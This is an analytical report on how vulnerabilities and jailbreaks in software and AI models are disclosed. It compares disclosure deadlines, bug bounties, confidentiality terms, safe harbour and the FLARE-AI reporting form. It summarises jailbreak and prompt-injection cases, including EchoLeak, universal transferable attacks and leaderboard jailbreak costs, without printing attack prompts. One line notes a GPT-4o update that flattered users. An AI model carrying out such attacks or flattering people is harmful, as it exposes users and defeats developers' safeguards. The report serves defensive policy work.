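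Anthropic and Project Zero both think AI has made rediscovery more common. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic as "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", but gives no figure. Individual cases fit the claim. For example, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

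According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered some of its totals in November after finding that many of its reports described the same bugs. If one company's tools keep finding the same bugs, an attacker's tools may well find them too. This is weak evidence, however, because searches of the same code by related models are not independent.

Public records show less change. Lbath and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 CVE records and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and reports of severe bugs at least a decade old became several times as frequent. But the time from report to fix, and from disclosure to attack, had not changed noticeably. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and public records can't include attacks that nobody has detected. Companies that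 build the tools might see a change before it appears in the records, but Anthropic and Google made their claims while defending new policies that depend on those claims.

### Why faster attackers don't always justify a shorter deadline

AI also changes how much harm publication does. Project Zero long argued that publishing the occasional unfixed bug barely helped attackers, because its reports usually covered one of several flaws an attacker would need to combine, and anyone able to do the rest could probably find a substitute. If that is right, publication hardly increases the daily harm, and a short deadline is nearly always better.

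Language models reduce that remaining work. Suppose they raise the harm from a secret flaw to 10 units a day, as in the last column of the table, but also raise the harm from a public, unfixed flaw from 20 to 60. The 45-day deadline still leads to 450 units of harm, while the 30-day deadline now leads to 600. Faster attackers therefore justify a shorter deadline only if AI helps them more with finding secret flaws than with using published ones.

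The developer can make this question irrelevant by meeting the deadline. If AI tools help it finish on day 30 instead of day 35, the total falls to 300 units, however dangerous publication would have been. Some developers seem able to do this. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero wrote that volunteer projects had fixed every bug the team reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except one that took 31. Those projects had 90 days, so they were not rushing to meet a deadline.

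### The deadlines that companies set

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have a policy for the bugs they find in other people's software, but none of these policies covers flaws that outsiders find in the companies' own AI models.

| | Time before publication | More time for a fix? | Delay after a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity bugs, 45 for others | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | Usually 30 days before full details, longer in some cases |
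| Project Zero | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | Only on rare occasions, for hardware | None |
| OpenAI | No fixed period | Usually waits for the vendor's consent | No fixed period |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is the only one of the three policies that explicitly mentions exposure. After a patch comes out, the company may hold back full technical details for more than 30 days if "the affected footprint is unusually broad". The longer wait makes sense for software that customers must install, since more installations generally take longer to update. The clause doesn't change the deadline for the patch itself. If attackers are already using a bug, Anthropic aims to publish within seven days, with a possible seven-day extension.

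Project Zero will ignore severity when it sets disclosure deadlines. It reasons that a worse bug does more damage but is no more likely to be discovered, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Likewise, in the example above, greater damage multiplies every total by the same factor, so the best deadline doesn't change.

Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious bugs can also be justified, because a maintainer with more reports than time has to choose which bugs to fix first. Vendors made a related complaint to Project Zero, warning that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the bugs it reported before more severe ones reported by others. Attackers may also look hardest for the bugs that would give them the most, in which case severity does affect rediscovery.

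The companies also disagree about how long to withhold details after a patch is released. Project Zero used to wait up to 30 days so that users could install the patch. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team dropped this period because language models can turn a patch into a working attack almost immediately, so waiting gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits, but has shortened the period from 45 days to 30.

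The disagreement depends on how many attackers study patches and how many wait for someone to explain them. Neither policy covers the whole period of danger, because many machines stay unpatched long after a fix exists. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of a company's machines, and Anthropic attributes a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. Harm from flaws in ordinary software therefore continues after the day of the fix, although in the table it stops that day.

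OpenAI keeps reports private by default and doesn't commit to a timeline. It may publish without consent, for example if attackers are exploiting the flaw or the vendor doesn't respond. This flexibility helps when a repair is unusually hard, but it gives vendors much less reason to hurry, since they can't tell when OpenAI will publish. OpenAI adopted the policy in September 2025, before the other two companies announced their shorter deadlines.

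A deadline also works only if the finder keeps to it. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, noted in June 2026 that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 more days on serious bugs that were already overdue. The extension was kind to maintainers under pressure, but it may lead them to expect that they can negotiate later deadlines too.

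### More reports than repairs

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12 per cent. In late May it had reported 1,596 and knew of 97 patches. Between those dates it sent about 21 reports a day while maintainers released about three patches a day.

The 12 per cent figure somewhat overstates the problem. Many reports were recent, and 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside firm checking them, so some may describe bugs that don't exist. Maintainers may also decide that a real bug isn't worth fixing. On the other hand, a patch counts as soon as it comes out, even if few users have installed it.

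The volunteer projects that fixed Project Zero's bugs within a month were dealing with a team that finds several vulnerabilities a week. Anthropic's average of more than seven reports per project is a heavier burden, particularly if many arrive together, because a deadline that is generous for one bug can be impossible to meet for ten. If a maintainer can fix one bug a week and receives ten on the same day, each with a 30-day deadline, she fixes only four in time. The finder then publishes the other six, and the last of them stays public and unfixed for 40 days.

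*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this problem for a company's connected computer systems. In the model, when discovery speeds up and repair doesn't, staff sort reports less well, the backlog grows and attackers have more unfixed flaws to use. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects Project Zero's deadlines to harm maintainers too, and wrote that they would eventually "burn out and give up".

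Anthropic says it won't send a project large numbers of findings without first trying to agree on a pace. If it sent one bug a week to the maintainer described above, she would meet every deadline, but she wouldn't hear about the tenth bug until day 63. The deadline is counted from when the finder sends a report, but the risk of rediscovery starts when the finder's tools find the bug, or earlier, so a 30-day deadline can come at the end of a much longer wait. In November, Anthropic had 37,966 candidate findings, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them.

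### Timing for flaws in AI models

The same reasoning leads to different answers for different AI flaws. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice in ordinary use, publishing the flaw adds no harm and may prevent some, because users who know about it can check the answers. The developer should hear about it immediately, but there is little reason to delay publication.

Prompt injection flaws are closer to ordinary software flaws. Microsoft needed about four months to fix EchoLeak in its Copilot assistant. If Aim Security had published after 90 days, attackers would have had a working method for some weeks before the fix. Microsoft knew of no customers harmed in the meantime, so waiting seems to have been right, though Aim couldn't have known that in advance. An early warning without the method would have let cautious customers restrict what the assistant could read.

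Ninety days is probably too long to keep a jailbreak private. Many people look for jailbreaks, so someone else is likely to find the same one, and developers can often train a filter quickly. Anthropic deployed a new classifier within three weeks of the report that led to the suspension of Fable 5. A deadline of a few weeks would suit a jailbreak that affects only one developer's hosted model. If it also works on other companies' models, the finder has to give the slowest company time to fix it or accept that publication will expose that company's users.

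Project Zero's argument against waiting to publish details after a fix is also weaker for hosted models. Attackers can compare old and new versions of ordinary software to see what changed, but a developer that changes a filter on its own servers releases nothing to compare, so the details can stay secret. Users don't need time to install the fix unless they have pinned an older version, so the main remaining reason to wait is that the method, or a variation on it, may still work somewhere.

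### How much to publish

A finder can reveal that a flaw exists without explaining how it works. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of reporting a bug, a policy that began as a trial (Willis, 2025). The notices leave out technical details, proof-of-concept code and anything else that would materially help someone find the bug, according to TechRadar's *Google says it will start disclosing security issues much quicker than before*. Their main purpose is to tell companies that build on the product to expect a fix. For example, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a bug in Apple's macOS Frameworks that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

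Anthropic reveals even less at first. For each finding it publishes a *hash*, a string of characters that a program calculates from the full description. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the bug, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it produces the same hash. This proves that the company had written the description by the time it published the hash. Anthropic publishes the severity after the maintainer receives the report, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends.

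Project Zero defends its notices by arguing that all complex software has bugs, so attackers learn almost nothing from hearing about one more. The same is usually true of jailbreaks, since the UK's AI Security Institute has found universal ones in every system it has tested. It is less true of a model with a strong reputation for security. Suppose an attacker would gain $500,000 from a jailbreak, a search costs $100,000, and she thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of success. Her expected gain is $50,000, so she doesn't try. If a credible announcement that a jailbreak exists raises her estimate to 40 per cent, her expected gain rises to $200,000 and the search becomes worthwhile.

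#### Aggregate results

Testers can also publish how often attacks succeed or how much effort they take. The AI Security Institute has been cautious about this. In May 2024 it published results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple. When it later published how long it took to find universal jailbreaks, it didn't name the models or explain how it broke them. The institute depends partly on developers' cooperation, which it could lose by embarrassing them publicly. But customers can't use anonymous results to choose a safer model, and a developer with weak safeguards faces no public pressure.

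FAR.AI names the models. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives the overall costs and puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks at $24. FAR.AI published excerpts from real jailbreaks in its technical report but, according to the announcement, withheld some attacks. FAR.AI did not say in the announcement whether it had told the developers before publishing.

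Naming a weak model helps attackers choose a target. In this case the extra danger was probably small, because FAR.AI says the components of some of the jailbreaks were already on public forums and in code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. An attacker who would have tried several models anyway saves a little time. Buyers and regulators get a comparison they could not easily have made themselves, and xAI and Google get a public reason to improve.

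#### Full methods

Academic authors often publish everything. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described an automated way to find jailbreaks and released the code. Before publishing, they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They defended full publication by arguing that similar techniques were already in the literature and that any dedicated team could eventually have discovered theirs. Other researchers have since used the method widely to test new defences.

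Such tests are one of the best arguments for openness. *The Attacker Moves Second* could break most of a dozen published defences because their details were public, and a developer that relies on an untested defence may give its users false confidence. Open publication also lets outsiders settle disputes. In the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak, most experts had to rely on accounts from people with a stake in the answer. Private sharing also never reaches everyone who needs a warning.

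In their influential paper *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers should be more cautious about disclosure and shouldn't simply adopt the norms of computer security. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well each can use it, and whether an effective defence exists and can spread. Software security has tended to favour openness because a patch usually removes the flaw and can easily reach most users. Where no such remedy exists, publication may mainly help attackers.

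Jailbreaks often fail that test. The fix may be partial, and other models may still have the same weakness. Project Zero could defend releasing demonstration code because attackers usually had to do substantial further work to use it, but a novice may be able to copy and use a jailbreak within a minute. Defenders can get much of the benefit privately. The filters in *Rapid Response* needed only one example of each strategy, and nobody had to publish those examples. Waiting is also easier to reverse than publishing, because a finder can't take back a published method.

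Both arguments are sound, but they mostly concern different readers. The public needs to know that a flaw exists, which products have it, how serious it is and how often the attack works. Finders can usually release this within weeks, or at once if users can protect themselves. Researchers who want to check the claim need the full method, which they can get under a confidentiality agreement until developers have fixed and retested the models known to be vulnerable. After that, finders can usually reasonably publish the method if the model is hosted.

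The answers a jailbreak produces should be treated separately from the method, because accurate instructions for making a nerve agent remain dangerous even after developers have blocked the method in every model. Finders should leave such material out permanently and report only how accurate or complete it was.

Waiting doesn't make it safe to publish a jailbreak method for an open-weight model, because people who want to misuse the model can keep the old copy. Whether to publish the method then depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what they can already do. If existing tools give the same help, publishing adds little risk and lets others test their own models. If the jailbreak gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere, the finder has good reason to publish the results and keep the method private indefinitely.

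## Where can a flaw be reported, and who else is told when many systems share it?

It is fairly easy to report an ordinary software bug in an AI product to someone who can fix it, and the largest developers pay for such reports. Reporting a jailbreak is much harder. When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder usually has to contact each company separately.

Suppose a researcher with no contacts in the industry finds a universal jailbreak that gets ChatGPT to give detailed help with biological weapons. A week later she learns that it also works on Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Grok.

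### What each developer accepts

OpenAI pays its highest rewards for security bugs, and it raised them in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, bonuses for a new feature, a good report and a loyal participant can raise a $100,000 reward to $171,925. The article also reports that a team that found a way to read users' private chats had received only $5,000.

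The researcher's jailbreak doesn't count as a security bug. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for dangerous flaws that aren't conventional vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts prompt injections that take over a user's agent, other harmful actions by agents, and ways around account bans. SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $7,500 at launch. But this programme excludes jailbreaks too. OpenAI's examples of what it doesn't want are a model using rude language and a model repeating what anyone can find with a search engine, and the researcher's finding resembles neither.

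For prompt injection, the Safety Bug Bounty requires that the attack work at least half the time. This threshold saves engineers from chasing failures they can't reproduce, but it doesn't account for how many people the attack can reach. If criminals put an injection in front of 10 million people's assistants and it works 10 per cent of the time, it compromises a million people but doesn't qualify. An injection that works 60 per cent of the time qualifies even in a feature with 10,000 users, where it compromises at most 6,000 people. The finder also needs many trials to show that an attack meets the threshold. In 20 trials, an attack with a true success rate of 60 per cent has about a 13 per cent chance of succeeding fewer than 10 times.

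OpenAI pays for some biological jailbreaks through private campaigns that researchers apply to join. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) took applications for three weeks and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions. A later campaign covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*. A jailbreak that worked in ChatGPT but not in desktop Codex would have earned nothing, although ChatGPT has far more users.

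Anthropic has three channels. Its public bug bounty covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks. For those, Anthropic lists an email address in the bounty's policy and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. The channel that suits the researcher best is Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed biological information. It runs all year, but she has to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic then gives her its test questions and free access to a model with the same safeguards as its latest release.

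The third channel is for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic announced it in July 2026, together with its draft severity scale. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic made these terms more generous than those for biology because the suspension of Fable 5 put it under pressure. That is plausible, but the terms may also differ because security researchers are used to sharing working attacks with one another, whereas few people have a good reason to see accurate instructions for a biological weapon.

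The other three companies offer the researcher much less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) all exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Longpre and colleagues found that Google's programme does accept three of the four categories of prompt attack it defines, but sends problems with content elsewhere. For Gemini, the researcher would have to use the feedback buttons or a form for illegal content. xAI gives an email address for problems with its models.

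### Why developers keep the scope narrow

OpenAI will consider some flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Most jailbreaks don't meet the second condition, because a developer can block one and still leave many others. A developer that paid a bounty for every jailbreak could therefore spend a great deal, with no obvious end to the payments.

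The more people use a system, the more reports its developer has to review. Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot each week, and one in 100,000 of them reports a jailbreak. The developer would receive 8,000 reports a week, most of them trivial or duplicates. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 33 full-time staff. Anthropic already reserves the right to close unverified reports written by scanners or AI tools.

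This is a good reason to sort reports carefully, but not to leave people without a suitable channel. Reporters could state on a short form whether the jailbreak works across many requests and whether the answers go beyond what a search engine finds, so that staff could read the most serious reports first. A company could also pay only for severe jailbreaks and accept others without payment, as Anthropic does for cyberattacks.

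Money may still matter for the worst flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an earlier warning from Anthropic that a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate alternative pays well. The researcher in the example wants to help, so a quick reply might be enough for her. A bounty is more useful for people who would otherwise sell the jailbreak or not bother to report it.

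### Confidentiality without an end date

If Anthropic accepts the researcher into its biological programme, she may say publicly that she takes part, but she needs Anthropic's consent to describe any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish what she submits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from OpenAI, whose agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

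Unlike an ordinary embargo, these agreements have no end date. When Anthropic finds a serious bug in someone else's software, it aims to publish within 30 days, but it makes no similar commitment to people who find jailbreaks in Claude. Its public bug bounty is less restrictive than the biological programme because Anthropic supports, in principle, the finder's right to publish. It still asks finders to wait for its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it.

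HackerOne, the platform that runs Anthropic's bounties, lets its customers disable disclosure. When a customer does so, HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* prohibit finders from publishing any report without the customer's consent, including duplicates and reports the customer has rejected.

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Participants in Anthropic's programme see its test questions and learn about its safeguards, and an attacker could use both. The answers to those questions may also be dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before the fix could cause serious harm. The case for keeping some jailbreaks private after a fix is also stronger than they allow, because the same method may still work on another company's model.

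That last reason supports telling the other company, but the agreements don't clearly permit it. If the researcher reports to Anthropic under its biological terms, she may break her contract by writing to Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest narrower agreements. Full prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. This would preserve nearly all the protection against misuse, and the main downside for the developer would be embarrassment.

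Secrecy also discourages people from taking part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe complaints on Hacker News about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biological bounty, including one from someone who had the right interests but found the agreement too demanding. Many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead. We can't tell from a few online comments how many skilled people stay away, but the developers could find out by offering the same bounty with narrower terms and comparing the applications.

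### Grading and unanswered reports

In the biological programme, Anthropic alone decides whether a jailbreak reveals enough to earn a reward, using an internal marking scheme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release. The two write that, even with those contacts, developers dispute severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

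They want each developer to publish its marking scheme in enough detail for a specialist to apply it. Someone who found a flaw could then appeal to an independent expert, much as Cattell and colleagues' procedure allows. If the developer overruled the expert, a senior manager would have to approve the decision, and the company would count it in published statistics. In biology, developers would need to be careful about how much detail they published, since a precise list of what makes an answer dangerous could help an attacker. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum's draft rating gives developers a common scale, but they still do the grading themselves.

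People who report a flaw may never get a real reply. Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear steps for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's feedback buttons, which let them label an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it. Nobody acknowledged the report. Google warns on its form for reporting illegal content that it may take no action.

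These few attempts come from people campaigning for a different system, and a company can fix a flaw without replying to the person who reported it. But a finder who gets no reply can't tell whether to wait, write again or go elsewhere. By contrast, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its public bug bounty within three business days.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason companies leave reports unanswered. If a company records a danger and doesn't fix it, plaintiffs may use the record against it in court. They cite legal scholars who raised this possibility in 2024, but offer no evidence that it caused any particular report to go unanswered. OpenAI and Anthropic face similar lawsuits and still invite reports, so liability can't be the whole explanation. A lack of staff would also leave reports unanswered.

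### Safe harbour

The researcher may also worry about the consequences for herself, because asking a model for help with a weapon breaks most developers' rules, whatever her motive. A safe harbour is supposed to remove that worry, but the usual wording was written for people who test servers and websites.

In its bug bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who try in good faith to follow the rules. Testers must stay out of other people's accounts, keep no data, go no further than they need to prove the flaw, and never demand payment by threatening to publish. Anthropic alone decides whether someone has acted in good faith. Because the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, it is unclear whether the promise covers someone who reports a jailbreak by email. The promise also covers only legal action, so Anthropic could still close that person's account.

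To deal with this uncertainty, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, not to sue, and to waive conflicting terms of service for that testing. If someone else takes legal action against the tester, the company also agrees to make clear that the testing was authorised. These terms fit the researcher's situation much better than a promise written for servers.

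Its protection applies only to companies that adopt it and only to systems they control, so she would need it from all five developers. A company's promise also can't bind a prosecutor or another company. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's older, now-closed disclosure programme says the platform's general safe harbour covers it, but the field for the AI version is blank. That field is also blank in the record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy. A blank field is weak evidence of whether the AI version applies, so a tester would do better to ask the company in writing.

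Some material is illegal to possess regardless of the reason. Longpre and colleagues point out that a researcher who documents a model producing sexual images of children may commit an offence by keeping or sending the evidence. Few of the reporting forms they examined warn people about this. A developer cannot solve the problem by offering a safe harbour, because it cannot suspend the criminal law.

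### When several companies share the flaw

In 2023, Zou and colleagues developed attacks using open-weight models and found that the same attacks could also work on other developers' commercial chatbots, whose parameters they could not see. The attacks succeeded on about two thirds of the test requests to Google's PaLM 2, but on only about 2 per cent of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. Someone who finds a flaw therefore can't assume that other models share it or that they don't, so each model has to be tested.

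The models in that experiment are obsolete, but old techniques can still work on new models. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty, tests each new model with jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones. In June 2026 it announced that it already had eleven that worked on Fable 5. Its business depends on such findings, and the announcement doesn't establish how dangerous the eleven were. They may all be narrow, since FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak in the same model.

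*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) also suggests that developers could learn from one another's defences. FAR.AI counted 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, all built from techniques that were already public. According to FAR.AI, other leading developers had defended their models against such techniques. xAI and Google therefore needed to copy a defence or build their own, and a system that only passes on reports of attacks would have done little to help them.

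The researcher's jailbreak is new, so warnings matter more. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. If she tells only OpenAI, the other four developers may never learn of the jailbreak. OpenAI would have to test its rivals' products to find out whether they were vulnerable, and would gain little commercially from warning them.

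She must therefore contact all five herself, each under different rules. For conventional vulnerabilities, Anthropic promises never to stop finders from reporting similar flaws in other companies' services. The published summary of its confidentiality agreement for biological jailbreaks includes no exception for such reports. It may be safest for her to tell every developer before she signs anything, although she could lose the reward.

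### How FLARE-AI sends one report to many places

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce this work. They first compared twelve reporting systems from AI developers, government agencies, security groups and AI incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports. Nine had some route to public disclosure, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organisations, though they may not use it often.

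The shortest form, for OpenAI's security bounty, had seven fields. The longest had 53 and was for a database of attacks on AI run by MITRE, the nonprofit that also manages the CVE catalogue. Someone who reported a flaw to OpenAI's security bounty, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and MITRE, and completed every field, would fill in between 102 and 121 fields, many of them with the same facts.

Longer forms are not always more useful. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the finder accessed it and the finder's location, because one model may appear in many products with different safeguards. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, which changes how urgent it is. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about this.

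Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and the rest came from bounty platforms, incident databases, coordinating bodies and similar groups. Security researchers also used early versions to report real flaws they had found. People who find flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted a thorough one. FLARE-AI requires six answers and has between 17 and 30 fields, depending on the finder's earlier answers.

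The form begins with yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already harmed someone, whether a person with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual material depicting children. If the answer to the last is yes, the form stops and directs the person reporting to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine whether the program treats the report as an incident or as a flaw that might cause one, and whether the form includes questions about attackers.

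The researcher then picks the affected systems, describes the problem and adds any evidence she has. FLARE-AI suggests developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases that might need the report, and sends a machine-readable version to each one she chooses, either directly or by email. Developers can receive the full technical details while public databases get a limited version. She can also download the report and send it herself, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

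This gives the finder control, but she can route the report correctly only if she knows which systems are affected. If she tests only ChatGPT, she will probably tag only ChatGPT, and the program cannot detect that Gemini shares the flaw. Academics who tried the form were unsure whether to select every affected model, and suggested adding a way to report that a flaw was common across developers. Someone with wide access to models would have to test for shared flaws, and few finders have the time or money to do so.

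The number of users indirectly affects the ratings on the FLARE-AI form. Academics pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation may do little harm to one person but severe harm across a population, so the form has separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society. The GPT-4o update that flattered its users would have received a low individual rating for most conversations and a much higher societal one. But FLARE-AI doesn't use these ratings to notify the developers of the most popular systems first.

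Longpre and colleagues have tested whether people can use the form, but not whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the design, and several organisations have agreed to connect their systems, but a developer can still ignore a well-organised report. The consultation concentrated on North America and Europe, so people who find flaws elsewhere may face obstacles that the team didn't hear about.

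### Who can coordinate the developers?

FLARE-AI delivers reports but doesn't negotiate with anyone. In 2025 Longpre, Appel and others proposed three reforms in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*: standard reports, broad disclosure programmes with a safe harbour, and shared infrastructure for passing flaws to everyone affected. FLARE-AI provides the standard reports and part of the shared infrastructure. Developers would have to provide the disclosure programmes and safe harbour themselves.

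CERT/CC already does some of the negotiating. It accepts reports about any company's systems, allows anonymity, contacts the vendors and can publish a notice if they don't respond. It has handled jailbreaks that affected several chatbots, as well as David Kuszmar's report to OpenAI. But Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers had heard of it. It also can't order anyone to fix a flaw, and it would need much more capacity in biology and chemistry to judge the most dangerous jailbreaks.

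The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute suggested in September 2025 that developers adapt vulnerability disclosure to cover ways around a model's safeguards. They recommended a clear scope and reports that staff can easily track and reproduce, and warned that disclosure programmes take work to run and can't make up for weak security elsewhere. Such programmes would give researchers a proper channel for reporting a flaw to each company, but wouldn't by themselves ensure that the companies told one another about it.

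Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have agreed to share information about such flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and publish figures on how often they do. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether members share hundreds of warnings or almost none. The agreement covers only Forum members, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member when the Forum announced it in March 2025.

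Barton-Cooper and Gleave's larger proposal is an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would verify each finder's identity, accept reports all year and grade them by a common standard, with specialists to check dangerous answers. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay them from a developer-funded pool, and release figures on how quickly each company acted.

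Under the proposal, the researcher would deal with one organisation, and no single developer could suppress her report. But checking everyone's identity would exclude people who can only report anonymously, such as an employee who fears dismissal. The developers would also help write the grading standard and pay the bounties, so the clearing house would need enough independence to give its funders bad marks.

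Telling governments at once is the most debatable part. In the Fable 5 case, American officials ordered restrictions on the model before the company and outside experts had agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. Officials would have a better basis for deciding if the clearing house graded each report before sending it to them. If they received ungraded reports, developers might fear that a minor finding would lead to another suspension and become less willing to join.

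| Route | Who hears of the flaw | Who chooses them | Do the most widely used systems come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's bounty | That developer | The finder, who may then be unable to tell others | Only if the finder starts with them |
| FLARE-AI | Any of the listed developers, agencies and databases | The finder | No set order |
| CERT/CC | The affected vendors it identifies | CERT/CC, with the finder's help | Case by case |
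| Frontier Model Forum | Other members | The member that has the report | Often in effect, because members run most of the popular chatbots |
| Proposed clearing house | All affected developers and relevant government bodies | The clearing house | No, everyone hears at once |

### Should the largest developers hear first?

Each extra recipient of a report could leak it. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 6 per cent with three recipients and 33 per cent with twenty. Repairs can also reveal a flaw. The companies working on Spectre and Meltdown had planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders worked out much of the problem, partly from changes to Linux, and the companies published on 3 January.

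Suppose 20 products with 100 million users between them share a flaw, and each developer needs a month to fix it. For every million users, the flaw does 1 unit of harm a month while it is secret and 20 if it leaks. If a recipient leaks the flaw, they do so as soon as they hear of it. A coordinator can tell all 20 developers at once, or tell the three largest and wait a month before telling the other 17.

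Suppose also that a few determined attackers want a jailbreak that works on all 20 models. Until the last developer fixes it, the jailbreak does 100 units of harm a month while it is secret, or 2,000 a month after a leak. The table shows the expected harm in each case.

| Type of flaw | Three largest first | All 20 at once |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, three products have 90% of users | 285 | 732 |
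| Prompt injection, all products have equally many users | 834 | 732 |
| Jailbreak, all 20 models equally useful to attackers | 943 | 732 |

Telling the largest developers first is much better when most of the potential victims use their products. They can protect 90 million people before the other 17 developers can leak the flaw. If users are spread evenly, telling the others later leaves too many people unprotected. These figures are invented, and a lower chance of leaks would favour telling everyone at once, but the effect of a concentrated user base doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

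For the jailbreak, fixing the three most popular models first achieves almost nothing, because attackers can use any of the other 17. A coordinator should instead tell all the developers whose models give the same dangerous help, however few users they have. The coordinator can tell developers later if their models are too weak to give that help. If Grok gives the researcher the same biological answers as ChatGPT, the coordinator should tell xAI and OpenAI on the same day, even though ChatGPT has many more users.

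## What changes when the AI system is used where failure can injure people?

Ranking by number of users places most AI systems that can injure people too low. A power grid might have thirty control-room staff using a model and two million customers who would lose electricity if the model gave bad advice. Even a correct count of everyone at risk is only one of the three factors in expected harm, and the harm per person can be a thousand times larger in these systems than for most chatbot errors.

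### A small deployment that outranks a large one

Suppose one company's model runs both a popular chatbot and a product that suggests drug doses in 300 hospitals. Engineers find a different flaw in each and have time to fix only one this month. The numbers below are invented, and the last two rows measure harm in days of healthy life lost.

| | Chatbot | Hospital product |
|---|---|---|
| People it reaches in a year | 300 million | 90,000 |
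| Chance that the flaw harms each of them | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average loss to a person harmed | 1 day | 1,000 days |
| Expected loss in a year | 30,000 days | 90,000 days |

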